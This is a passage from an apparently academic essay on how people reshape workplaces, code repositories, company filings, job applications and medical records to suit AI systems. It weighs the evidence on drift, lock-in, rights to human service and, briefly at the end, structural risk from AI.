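Agents did follow the instructions. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, they explored and tested more, which is partly why they cost more. General overviews of the repository did not help. Khatri examined the near misses and found that agents had usually failed because of poor engineering, not because they lacked a fact about the project. In one repository, a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes seemed to help Claude, which ran it less often and finished about a quarter sooner. A short list of things an agent could not easily discover therefore seems more useful than a general overview.

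### The agent's own tools

Programmers call the software around a model its harness, which includes the model's standing instructions, tools and memory. OpenAI's team and Böckeler use the word more broadly, to include the arrangement of the repository, but the two kinds of change affect people differently. Improving the software around a model is like giving a warehouse robot a better gripper, which leaves the warehouse unchanged for the people who work there. Rearranging a repository changes a place that people may also have to use. An instruction file is in between, since it sits in the shared repository but people can ignore it.

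Changing only an agent's harness, which includes its tools, instructions and memory, can alter its results. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with GPT-5.4 and a single tool for running commands. Another agent using the same model studied the first agent's failures and edited its harness, predicting which tasks each edit would fix. The system could undo an edit if the next round's results didn't match the prediction. After ten rounds, success on the 89 tasks of the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. Adding only the new memory to the original harness raised success to 75.3%, while adding only the new instructions lowered it to 67.4%.

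But Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, doubt that such gains come from better harnesses. They ran a scaled-down form of the method on a corrected version of the benchmark and compared it with attempting each task five times. When the agents could see test results, the evolved harness averaged 69.7% across three models, against 67.6% for the original. Making five attempts and keeping any that passed gave 82.0%. Without test results, the evolved harness did slightly worse than the original. Harness changes were more useful in long, unfamiliar games, where tailoring the harness to each game beat repeated attempts by 80% on one benchmark.

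Neither study tests whether it helps to rearrange surroundings that people share. For code, the main evidence that it helps is OpenAI's own account, which has no comparison group. The evidence for websites is better controlled but comes from prototypes and simulations.

### Reading, repairing and leaving

People can still read OpenAI's repository, and its written design decisions should help a new employee as much as they help Codex. But the amount of code makes it hard for people to check. If an engineer can carefully check 200 lines an hour, seven engineers would need about 18 weeks of full-time work to check a million lines, and Codex would keep changing the code during that time. The team does not require a person to review changes, and agents do nearly all the reviewing.

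Codex tends to copy existing patterns in the code, including bad ones, and the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They now have Codex do this cleanup on a schedule. Lopopolo says nobody yet knows how coherent such a system will remain over several years.

The team could probably replace Codex with another company's agent, since its instructions are ordinary text that other agents can read. Giving up agents altogether would be much harder. Seven people could hardly maintain the code by hand, having written none of it that way, so the company would have to hire many more engineers or abandon part of the product. This dependence is close to lock-in, but it is not drift, because the team chose the arrangement knowingly and nobody has shown that it serves users worse.

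Drift is more likely across the industry. Böckeler expects that teams may choose technologies and program structures because agents handle them well, and that programmers' own tastes will matter less. She also doubts that older, untidy programs will always be worth adapting. A programmer who preferred an unusual language might then find fewer jobs and fewer people to help her, even though no one had decided to get rid of the language. So far this is only a forecast. Böckeler also observes that what is good for people is often good for AI, in which case some of the convergence would help programmers.

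### Whether stronger models need less preparation

Stronger models seem to need less help with any given task. Language models can already use many pages that nobody marked up for them. In Elnaffar and Rashidi's experiment, the model that did best on the ordinary shop gained least from the agent-ready one, rising from 64% to 94%, while the weakest rose from 32% to 86%. Lin and colleagues found something similar when they tried their finished harness with other models. DeepSeek's model gained 10.1 points, while GPT-5.4 gained 2.3 at two other settings. The weakest model was an exception, gaining only 5.1.

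The total amount of preparation may still grow. OpenAI's engineers built log searches and layered checks so that Codex could work alone for six hours and take a new feature from request to release. It could already write a single function without them. The engineers used a more capable machine for larger jobs and then adapted its surroundings to those jobs, as we would expect from Floridi's growth claim.

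Some preparation is mainly meant to protect people rather than make up for a machine's weaknesses. When a shop makes an agent get Maria's approval before paying, or her bank limits what it can spend, the restriction is more like the fence around a factory robot than the clamp that holds the car door. A more capable agent would need less help of the kind the clamp provides, but people would have at least as much reason to restrict what it can do.

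## Company reports, job applications and medical notes written for machines

A shop can keep separate pages for AI agents and customers, but a company normally files one annual report and a job applicant sends one letter. If a program reads the text first, any changes the writer made for the program also reach anyone who reads it later. These texts are a good test of Floridi's claim that people end up adjusting to machines, because here people change how they write and describe themselves.

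### Annual reports with fewer negative words

Companies listed in the United States file regular reports with the financial regulator, the SEC, which posts them in a public database. Investors' programs download the reports in bulk, and some trade on what they extract. While chief executive of the hedge fund Man Group, Luke Ellis took coaching to avoid words and phrases that such programs might pick up when he spoke. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) asked in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* whether companies in general do something similar.

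They first estimated how many of a company's readers were machines. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in a day or belonged to a known web crawler. They then used downloads of a company's filings over the previous four quarters to predict the machine readership of its next filing. They also scored how easily a program could process each filing, for example how easily it could separate the tables from the text and extract the numbers.

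Companies that expected more machine readers filed reports that were easier for machines to read. When machine downloads were one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies), machine readability was 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher. Other downloads had no such relation to readability, which suggests that companies were responding to machines and not just to attention. This adaptation is mostly harmless, since a table with proper headings helps people too.

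Their findings about word choice are more worrying. Analysts who counted negative words in company reports used to rely on a general list from Harvard, but almost three quarters of the words it classed as negative, such as "liability", are usually neutral in a financial report. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for finance, which became the leading one for programs that score the tone of financial texts. If companies write for machines, those with many machine readers should have begun to avoid the words on the new list after 2011, but not those on the old one.

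Companies with many machine readers and companies with few had moved in parallel until 2011, and then they diverged. After 2011, each additional standard deviation of machine downloads was associated with an extra fall of about 0.1 percentage points (one word in a thousand) in the share of words on the new list, or about 5% of the average share. Use of the Harvard words did not fall. Among the words that only the new list counts as negative, those that companies in general cut most included "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined". The ten largest cuts were between 10% and 35%.

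Cao and colleagues argue that the list caused the change. They reason that nobody can predict when a finance paper will appear in print, so its publication is unlikely to have coincided with an unrelated shift in how companies wrote. This is a good argument, although Loughran and McDonald had already posted their paper online in 2009, which makes 2011 a less exact starting point. Companies were also recovering from the financial crisis and may have had less bad news to report. But the result held after the researchers took account of restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives.

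They repeated the test with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that can judge whole sentences instead of counting words. After its release, companies whose shareholders were better equipped to use AI reduced their use of negative sentences more than other companies did. The data leave out 2018 and end in 2019, so they cover only one year after the release.

The pattern also fits the companies' incentives. Companies about to raise money avoided the negative words more, while those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits avoided them less. Managers seem to adjust their voices as well. In recordings of conference calls from 2010 to 2016, when machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, software rated managers' voices 0.28 standard deviations more positive, even after allowing for the company's earnings.

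Investors who read the reports themselves also get the blander wording. Cao and colleagues did not test whether people understood such reports less well, but they did find that trading costs rose more after filings with high machine readership. For each standard deviation increase in machine readership, the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell the shares widened by an extra amount equal to about 19% of the median gap. They think this happens because investors with machines briefly know more than the people they trade with.

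Investors who use machines may lose something as well. After 2011, the words on the new list became less useful for predicting share returns. Companies may have caused this by avoiding those words, but such predictions often stop working once somebody publishes them.

### Applicants who expect a machine

Companies knew which words to avoid because Loughran and McDonald had published their list, but job applicants usually have to guess what an AI assessor rewards. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, in which people who expected an AI assessor presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

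In one experiment, researchers asked 513 people to imagine applying to a college and told them that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI rated their own approach as more analytical (6.00 out of 7, against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Another study, of 1,166 people recruited to represent the US population, found a somewhat smaller effect, which was stronger among younger people than older ones.

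People also present themselves favourably to human assessors, so another study included a group who described themselves without being assessed. Their average analytical rating was 5.42, compared with 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. People therefore adjusted their self-descriptions for both, but more than twice as much for the AI. According to Goergen and colleagues, if a job required a score of 6, 27% of participants would qualify only under AI assessment. Some of them probably reached 6 by chance, since people seldom answer the same questions identically twice.

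The effect was smaller when applicants had something to gain. The researchers invited 1,789 people to compete for places in a real research pool by ranking eight of their own traits, four analytical and four intuitive. The ranks of the four analytical traits add up to 10 if they all come first and 26 if they all come last. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm and 18 for those who expected a person, a difference equal to moving one trait up two places. In a pilot on the freelancing website Upwork, 278 people applied for an event planner job. Those who expected an AI rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 for being analytical, against 4.02 for the others, but the researchers could not assign applicants to the two groups entirely at random.

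Telling applicants that a person would make the final decision reduced the effect. It disappeared when the researchers asked people to consider how their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and they ranked their traits much as they would for a human assessor. Another group, who had to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, presented themselves as less analytical than people who expected a person. An employer could use similar instructions, but would risk overcorrecting, which doesn't show what applicants are like either.

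These applicants are much like the website owners who published files for AI agents that hardly ever read them. In Floridi's parable of the marriage, H adjusts because A is inflexible. Here people adjusted to what they believed about the machine, so making it more flexible won't help unless they find out. Laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City now require many employers to disclose that they use AI assessment. Applicants have a right to know this, but knowing it also changes their behaviour. A rule that made employers explain what the system rewards would at least let applicants adjust to how it actually works.

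In a preregistered online experiment, *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* found that using a language model to help evaluate applicants reduced application rates, more so for women than for men. This happened even when a person also evaluated them.

### A reason to let AI write the application

Applicants who guess that a machine will favor machine-written text seem to be right. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models write descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. The researchers then had the same models choose between these descriptions and ones written by people, showing each pair in both orders. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, whereas human judges picked them 36% of the time.

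In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the models may simply favour a style without detecting who wrote the text, since nothing in the experiment labelled the authors. The human texts were at least not especially weak, because experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts, as Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al*. An applicant benefits from using AI whether the model detects the author or favours the style.

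If each model favoured its own writing, a job applicant would have to find out which one the employer uses. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the results and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to almost always detect a difference of five points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that the answer affects his business. His conclusion applies only to models released by 2024.

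Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether language models prefer CV summaries they wrote themselves. They took 2,245 human-written CVs from before language models became common and had nine models each rewrite the opening summary. Each model then compared its own summary with the original. After the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the writing, the larger models still chose their own summaries more often than the human ones, by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means that the model chose its own summary about 91 times in 100. Results were less consistent when the models compared their summaries with other models', and GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's more often than its own. The models saw only the summaries, so the preference would probably be weaker with the rest of the CV in view.

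Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with ten CVs for four interview places. CVs with a summary written by the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation.

Suppose ten equally good applicants compete for four interviews, and a CV written with AI is 1.4 times as likely to succeed as one written without it. If *k* of them use AI, each of the others has a chance of 4/(10 + 0.4*k*) of getting an interview, and each applicant who uses it has 1.4 times that chance.

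| Applicants using AI | Chance with AI | Chance without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40% |
| 1 | 54% | 38% |
| 5 | 47% | 33% |
| 9 | 41% | 29% |
| 10 | 40% | – |

Whatever the others do, an applicant improves her chances by switching to AI. The first to switch gains 14 percentage points, which the other nine lose between them. The last has to switch just to get back to the 40% she started with. By then all ten have their original chance again, but they all have to use AI.

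Xu and colleagues tested two partial remedies. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a CV reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82% to 61% and Llama's from 79% to 30%. Letting two small models vote alongside the main one reduced the preference to between 23% and 30%. Two voters who tossed coins would have halved the preference by themselves, so the second result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers also did not measure whether the panel could still recognise a good CV.

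Applicants may still compete over which AI model they use, even after all of them use AI to write their applications. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the letters out of ten. When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters by the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. In both cases, the lowest-scoring letters came from small models that an applicant can run free on a laptop.

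In the worst pairing, where the stronger candidates used one of these small models and the weaker candidates used a better one, the difference in letters pushed about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates off the shortlist. Ordinary noise in the scores displaced about two of the 25 anyway. The effect is modest overall, but serious for the people who lose an interview. The study included no letters written by people, so it cannot show whether the newer models still rate AI text above human text. The researchers also matched CVs to jobs the candidates had never applied for.

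Employers lose information as well. *Does AI Cheapen Talk* reports experiments in which candidates with access to generative AI wrote pitches that were better but more alike. The loss of information was equivalent to a 4% to 9% increase in screening errors, and evaluators wanted 6% to 9% more of the costlier kinds of evidence, such as background checks.

This comes close to drift. Employers adopt screening programs to cope with the number of applications, and each applicant sensibly writes for the program. As a result, letters reveal less about the people who send them, though nobody chose that outcome. An employer can get out of this fairly easily by ignoring letters and setting a short test of the work, but an applicant who needs a job this month has to keep writing for the program.

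### Medical records that interrupted the conversation

Doctors had to adjust to much less capable software. From 2009 the US government paid hospitals and practices to replace paper with electronic records. A doctor who once wrote a few lines now had to choose diagnoses from menus, tick boxes and enter orders in separate fields, because billing programs and databases could not use her prose. The record system was an envelope for those programs, and doctors had to convert each consultation into its format.

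Researchers soon measured how long this took. In 2016 Christine Sinsky and colleagues reported that 57 American doctors, observed for 430 hours, spent 27% of their time face to face with patients and 49% on records and desk work. In 2017 Brian Arndt and colleagues found that 142 family doctors in Wisconsin spent nearly six hours of an 11.4-hour working day in the electronic record, including 1.4 hours after the clinic closed. More recently, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* cites a survey of nearly 1,400 emergency doctors in which 31% said they spent more than six hours a week on records after their shifts.

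The software was only part of the problem. In 2018 Lance Downing and colleagues pointed out that doctors' notes in the United States were nearly four times as long as those in other countries, even where the doctors used the same record system. American payment rules and the fear of lawsuits encouraged long notes, and a simpler screen would not have changed those incentives.

Some hospitals paid other people to do their doctors' typing. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that human scribes reduced the time spent on documentation by 36% at two emergency departments. However, a person still had to translate speech into fields for a machine.

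### Scribes that listen

An AI scribe does this translation itself. It records the consultation, turns the speech into text, and uses a language model to draft a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. The doctor and patient can talk much as they would have before computers.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, found 13 studies of these scribes and judged two randomised trials to be the best evidence. In one, published in 2025, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual. Doctors with a scribe reported less exhaustion and a lower workload, by 40 points with DAX Copilot and 32 with Nabla on a 400-point scale. The other trial, with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin, also found less exhaustion. Participants in both trials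 knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers.

The scribes saved less time than these answers might suggest. In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, Nabla reduced the time doctors spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, or about half a minute on a five-minute note, while DAX Copilot made no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which may partly explain the small savings. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that savings tend to be largest among heavy users, whom most studies define as doctors using a scribe for at least 60% to 70% of their notes.

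Studies without a control group look more encouraging. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six American health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Some of this fall may come from the novelty of the scribes or from other changes that month. The systematic review's pooled estimate for documentation time ranges from a large saving to a moderate increase, and its range of expected results for burnout in a new setting includes no improvement.

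Scribes also replace some writing with checking. In simulated consultations, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation fell from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%, but the visits did not become significantly shorter. The drafts need checking. Doctors in the trial by Lukac and colleagues occasionally found mistakes in them that mattered clinically, and reported one mild safety incident. A doctor who skims the draft because she is tired could miss such a mistake.

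A scribe may also transcribe some patients more accurately than others. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech-recognition systems and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Current systems are much better, but if such a gap remains, some of the effort scribes save doctors will fall on patients who have to repeat themselves or speak less naturally.

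### Speaking for the scribe and writing for the insurer

Doctors do seem to adapt their speech to the scribe in one way, by saying aloud what they find during an examination. A scribe can record only what somebody says, so a doctor who examines a knee in silence must type her findings afterwards. Clinics commonly advise doctors to speak them instead. Many patients may like hearing what the doctor has found, but a frightened one may not want to hear her list what the lump could be. This looks like a much smaller adjustment than filling in menus, though few published studies have measured how often doctors make it or what patients think of it.

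Billing could bring back some of the old burden. Until 2021, American payment rules for office visits depended partly on how many details of the history and examination the doctor had recorded. Payment now depends on the complexity of the decisions or the time spent, but thorough notes can still justify a higher charge. A scribe can add detail with almost no extra work for the doctor, and companies that sell scribes advertise this. If insurers use programs to check claims, hospitals have a reason to adjust their scribes' notes to those programs, much as companies adjusted their reports to a list of words. The next doctor would then have to find the important sentence in a longer note. This is plausible but not yet well documented.

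Even so, in medicine some of the adjusting has shifted from people back to machines. Electronic records made doctors break a conversation into fields, and language models now do much of that for them. Better technology alone does not guarantee this, because employers can use the same kind of model to score applicants' letters. A doctor uses the model for her own work and can correct its draft before she signs, while an applicant rejected by an employer's screening program seldom learns what she should have written.

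## What the cases share and where they differ

In every group of cases somebody changed a setting to suit a machine, but often somebody else had to live with the change.

| Case | What people changed | Who decided | Who bears most of the cost | Does an unadapted alternative remain? | Has better AI reduced the need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses | Floors, storage and pace | The employer | Pickers | At older sites | A little |
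| Streets, for ordinary cars | Crossing rules, then layout | Motoring groups, councils, voters | Pedestrians | In few places | No AI involved |
| Streets, for driverless taxis | Mostly digital maps | The company and regulators | The company, and road crews when cars fail | Yes | Yes, greatly |
| Homes with robot vacuum cleaners | Furniture, rugs and clutter | The household | The household | Yes | Yes |
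| Shop websites | Labels, files and agent interfaces | The shop | The shop | Yes | Yes, for each task |
| OpenAI's code repository | Documents, structure and checks | The engineers | The engineers | Not for that product | For each task, but the jobs grew |
| Company reports | Wording and tone | Managers | Probably investors who read for themselves | No | No |
| Job applications | Letters and self-descriptions | Employers and applicants | Applicants | Seldom | No |
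| Medical records | Notes and consultations | Government, insurers, hospitals | Doctors and patients | Seldom | Partly |

Better AI reduced people's need to adapt most where they could refuse to use the machine or where its maker could not change the setting. Households could go back to an ordinary vacuum cleaner, so manufacturers had a reason to build robots that avoid socks. Waymo could not rebuild the streets, so it had to build cars that could handle them. But companies and job applicants write for machines that belong to investors and employers, and improvements in those machines have mostly changed how they tailor their writing.

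This exposes a gap in Floridi's view that people choose whichever is cheaper, a better machine or an adapted setting. His view is reasonable if the same person pays for both. But an employer who screens letters with a program pays only for the program. Part of the enveloping is done by applicants, who spend evenings rewriting their letters at no cost to the employer.

### When adaptation becomes drift

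Four conditions might turn adaptation into drift, where changes add up to a harmful result that nobody chose: people share the setting, those who decide do not bear the burden, people cannot opt out, and the change is hard to reverse. All four matter, but each fits at least one case badly.

A shared setting matters because one person's change to it affects everyone else there. A man who lifts his coffee table onto the sofa for his Roomba inconveniences nobody outside his home. Job applications fit this condition worst, since each letter passes between one applicant and one employer, yet they have come closer to drift than most of the other cases. Employers compare applicants with one another, so each improved letter makes the others look worse. The condition should therefore be that one party's adaptation affects other people, which happens most obviously when they share a place.

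The warehouse fits the second condition least well. Amazon decides and its pickers bear most of the burden, but this is an ordinary conflict of interest within one company. It differs from a situation where many parties decide and each ignores the burdens that fall on the rest, which economists call externalities. Job applicants bear a burden themselves when they write for a machine, but each one who uses AI also lowers the others' chances.

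Pedestrians in San Francisco can opt out of sharing the streets with driverless taxis only by staying indoors. But the taxis injure fewer of them than human drivers do, and nobody has rearranged the pavements. Being unable to opt out is therefore not enough for drift, because people must also lose something. Being able to opt out can still limit the harm, and when people do, whoever sells the machine may learn that something is wrong.

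OpenAI's repository would be among the hardest adaptations to reverse, but it is not drift, because its engineers chose it knowingly. Letters are a case of drift that would be easy to reverse, since an employer could stop reading them tomorrow. How hard an adaptation is to reverse seems to affect how long drift lasts more than whether it begins.

Drift is therefore most likely to begin when many parties adapt separately and each shifts part of the burden onto others. Company reports are an example if their blander wording makes them less useful to human readers, but Cao and colleagues did not test whether it does. Shop websites are not an example yet, but they would become one if many shops neglected the pages that people read. Customers without agents would then lose the alternative they have now, so people who can opt out when adaptation begins may not be able to later.

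### How lock-in works

Once an adaptation is locked in, no single party will pay to undo it. Past investment contributes to this because it leaves behind a system that is cheap to keep running, whereas going back requires new spending. A warehouse owner who gave up robots, for example, would have to buy carts and lay out aisles again. The money already spent is not itself a reason to stay, since nobody can recover it either way.

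Standards make the old way of working harder to restore because each party has to use the same formats as the others. A hospital that preferred plain notes to coded fields would still have to send insurers the codes they expect. Lost skills also make it harder. When a clerk who knew how to handle unusual cases on paper retires, her office may have nobody left to teach her successor.

The remaining cause is that each person gains by doing what others do, even when everyone ends up worse off. Suppose 100 residents of a town each have one errand a month with the council. They can go to the counter or fill in an online form made for a program to process. As people move online, the council cuts its counter staff, who also handle the forms the program rejects, so both routes get slower. With *k* residents online, an errand takes 30 + 0.3*k* minutes at the counter and 25 + 0.2*k* minutes online.

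| Residents online | Errand at the counter | Errand online |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes | – |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 50 | 45 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 99 | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 100 | – | 45 minutes |

Every resident saves time by switching, no matter when she does it. The first to switch cuts her errand from 30 minutes to about 25, and the last cuts hers from about 60 to 45. But once everyone has switched, the errand takes each of them 45 minutes instead of the original 30, and together they lose 25 hours a month. If an errand used to take ten minutes of a clerk's time, the council has saved at most about 17 hours a month, so the town as a whole has lost time.

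A resident who went back to the counter would now need an hour there, so returning would not restore the old service. The council would have to rehire staff first, and no single resident will pay for that. The loss came from the staff cuts rather than the form itself. If the council had kept enough staff to hold the times at 30 minutes for the counter and 25 for the form, everybody could have switched to the form and saved five minutes.

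Something like this may happen in real public services. *Comprendre la dématérialisation de l'accès aux droits*, a French-language study of online public services, reports that administrations often introduce online procedures quietly, with little debate about their effects, and sometimes cannot reverse the change. In a bill on its online services, the government of the Swiss canton of Geneva called the online channel "vital" for some offices because of the automation it brought. These offices depend on the automation even though Geneva also guarantees access in person by law.

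### Recorded, mechanical and programmable people

Floridi starts from a machine that does a task inside its envelope. Often, though, a person still does the task and a machine only keeps track of it. In *Surveillance and capture*, Philip Agre called this capture and contrasted it with surveillance. A camera above a packing table is surveillance, since it films the worker however she packs. Capture requires her to change how she works so that a computer can track her work.

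Agre described capture as a cycle. An analyst divides an activity into basic actions and writes rules for combining them. Managers make people follow the rules and install equipment that records each action. They can then study the records and reorganise the work again.

Electronic medical records work much like this. They are also envelopes for billing programs, but the idea of capture better explains why the consultation itself had to change. It also explains why an organisation may want people to adapt even when no machine will do their work, because the records are valuable in themselves.

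Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, adds that devices which sense their context without relying on capture face difficult design trade-offs. AI scribes illustrate one. The doctor can talk normally again, but a microphone records the whole conversation. Machines that can interpret ordinary behaviour may free people from adjusting to them, but may also bring back something like surveillance.

Collins and Kusch (1998), in *The Shape of Actions*, explain why a machine can sometimes take over a job without any change to its setting. They distinguish mimeomorphic actions, which people are content to do the same way each time, from polimorphic actions, whose proper form depends on the social situation. A military salute is mimeomorphic. Greeting a neighbour is polimorphic, because someone who used the same words every morning, even the morning after a funeral, would seem strange. A machine can copy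 some mimeomorphic actions because people already perform them mechanically.

Suppose a call centre makes its staff read from a script so that customers get consistent answers. A machine could later read the same script. The script doesn't count as enveloping, because the managers didn't write it for a machine, but it made the job easier to automate, much as enveloping would. Anyone looking only for changes made for machines would miss it.

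*Ways of going on* applies this distinction to medicine and also separates two obstacles that Floridi's idea of difficulty tends to conflate. Some actions, such as stitching a wound, are hard to mechanise because they are physically complicated, and a better robot hand would help. It would not help with actions such as telling a family bad news, which require an understanding that people acquire by growing up among other people.

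According to *Ways of going on*, machines cannot mimic polimorphic actions at all. This claim is now hard to maintain, at least for writing, because language models can produce a condolence letter that suits the family and the occasion. The models did learn from texts by people who had grown up in a society, but this means that machines can pick up a good deal of social understanding second-hand.

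In *Re-Engineering Humanity*, Frischmann and Selinger (2018) are more concerned with how people's habits change. They warn that smart technology may make people "increasingly predictable, and, worse, programmable". One of their examples is the technology writer Farhad Manjoo, who said Amazon's Echo speaker was well on its way to becoming his household's brain. Its assistant, Alexa, plays his music and places his orders. Frischmann and Selinger think it also trains him to shop and do household tasks in ways that suit Amazon.

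In his parable of the marriage, Floridi mainly blames the machine's inflexibility and leaves out its maker. Frischmann and Selinger explain why people might also adjust to a flexible and pleasant machine, whose maker earns more when customers act predictably. But Manjoo is only one enthusiastic customer, and he could unplug the speaker. Frischmann and Selinger also admit that claims that technology dehumanises people are mostly untested. The danger would be greater if people lost the ability to manage without such devices, since they could then find it hard to stop using them even if they were free to.

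### The right to deal with a person

Remedies can address each condition. A shop that gives AI agents a separate interface can adapt to them without affecting human customers. A legal limit on quotas makes every employer take account of pickers' injuries. Open data formats, and staff who still practise the old method, make a change easier to reverse. Floridi's preferred response, proactive design, could help with any of the conditions if designers heard from the people the changes harm.

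Some governments have tried to guarantee that people can deal with the state offline. Canton de Genève's *Loi sur l'administration en ligne* (2016) makes the canton's online services optional for residents. The services do not replace the counter or the post, and people can still get official decisions on paper. Zermatten (2024) reports in *Announcing Edgelands' Intercity Digital Pop-up Dialogue* that 94.21% of Geneva's voters approved a constitutional right to digital integrity in June 2023. The right includes "an offline life", which, according to Swissinfo, means that state services can never become entirely digital.

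The canton of Neuchâtel approved a similar right in November 2024. According to The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (2024), 91.51% voted in favour on a turnout of 28.74%.

The Neuchâtel right is narrower than the phrase "offline life" suggests. The parliamentary committee that drafted the text explains in *Intégrité numérique* (Grand Conseil de Neuchâtel, 2024) that residents may deal with a human being in the administration, and that public employees should not face excessive demands outside working hours. The right binds only the state, and the committee expected it to require no new spending or change in staff. The data protection commissioner told the committee that the text would draw attention to legitimate concerns but probably would not resolve them much better than existing law. The commissioner also complained of having only 1.8 full-time posts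 to check how cantonal and municipal bodies handle data.

Most of the evidence about how such a right works in practice comes from Geneva. *Cyberadministration à Genève* (État de Genève, 2026) cites the constitutional right and says that new online services will not threaten access to the government's counters. People already complete 85% of tax and debt-enforcement procedures online. But *Bilan de l'offre de cyberadministration* (État de Genève) puts the number of tax procedures at more than 550,000, so the remaining 15% is still over 80,000.

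The same review describes a survey of 483 people at the canton's main counters in early 2025. Of these, 58% had used the online procedures, 19% never had and 23% did not know about them. Those who did not know were often older or spoke another language. The counters therefore serve many residents who can use the website as well as those who can't.

These figures suggest that most people will go online even when they have a right not to. They don't establish that the constitutional right kept the counters open, because the 2016 law already protected them. No one seems to have compared the canton with a similar one that lacks the guarantee. A survey at the counters also could not reach people who had given up on the administration.

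An alternative required by law can also barely exist in practice. In June 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the government could require foreign nationals to apply for residence permits online, but had to offer an alternative to people who could not manage the online process. The Défenseur des droits, the national rights ombudsman, found in *L'Administration numérique pour les étrangers en France* (2024) that the state had complied late, and called the alternative a "phantom". Gisti, an immigrants' rights association, argues in a legal brief that people lost rights because they had no alternative to the online service.

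The ombudsman recommended an unconditional right to use a non-digital channel, because conditions can exclude the people the right is meant to help. Denmark, for example, makes online services compulsory in many areas but exempts people who cannot use them, as Prajapati (2026) explains in *The EU is digital by default, but human by right*. They have to ask for the exemption, which may be difficult for someone who struggles with official forms. Many people are at risk. Prajapati cites figures showing that 93% of Europeans used the internet every week in 2025, while 40% lacked basic digital skills.

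Belgium's constitutional court, in *Arrêt 126/2025* (Cour constitutionnelle, 2025), upheld Brussels' rules on digital public services on the understanding that authorities keep a counter, a telephone line and postal contact, or a non-digital substitute that is at least as good. Such a requirement could prevent the loss in the council office example, where the counter stayed open but took twice as long, though it would still need to be enforced. After Brussels adopted the rules in 2024, the literacy organisation Lire et Écrire and its allies turned to getting municipalities to provide more physical counters.

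Spain has extended a similar right to the private sector. In 2022 Carlos San Juan, a 78-year-old retired doctor, started a petition for better face-to-face service from banks, and more than 600,000 people signed it. A law of December 2025 lets customers of large companies ask for a person, but Prajapati points out that it does not cover the state. He also argues that human service helps everyone when the system fails, citing the power cut that stopped trains and cash machines across Spain and Portugal in April 2025. Clerks could have helped that day only if they were able to work without computers.

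None of these rights would do much for job applicants. An applicant is already free to write her own letter, but she then competes with people who used AI. A proposal in Zurich came closer to addressing her problem because it included a right not to be judged by a machine, according to the Kantonsrat Zürich, the cantonal parliament. Voters rejected both the proposal and the parliament's alternative on 30 November 2025 (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse*, 2025). Even with such a right, an applicant who insisted on a human reader might worry about looking difficult. Rules for all employers would probably help her more, because her disadvantage comes from what the other applicants do.

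## Could adapted environments end in loss of human control?

An adapted environment can leave people worse off even if nobody makes a mistake or means any harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that discussions of AI neglected such cases because they sorted dangers into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where somebody uses it for bad ends. Both categories focus on whoever acted last before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to also consider structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes incentives and surroundings.

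A risk is structural if its cause lies mainly in the situation, so that the danger would have stayed much the same even if one person had behaved better. One historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as their designers intended, but interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped to turn a crisis into a general war, though historians still dispute this.

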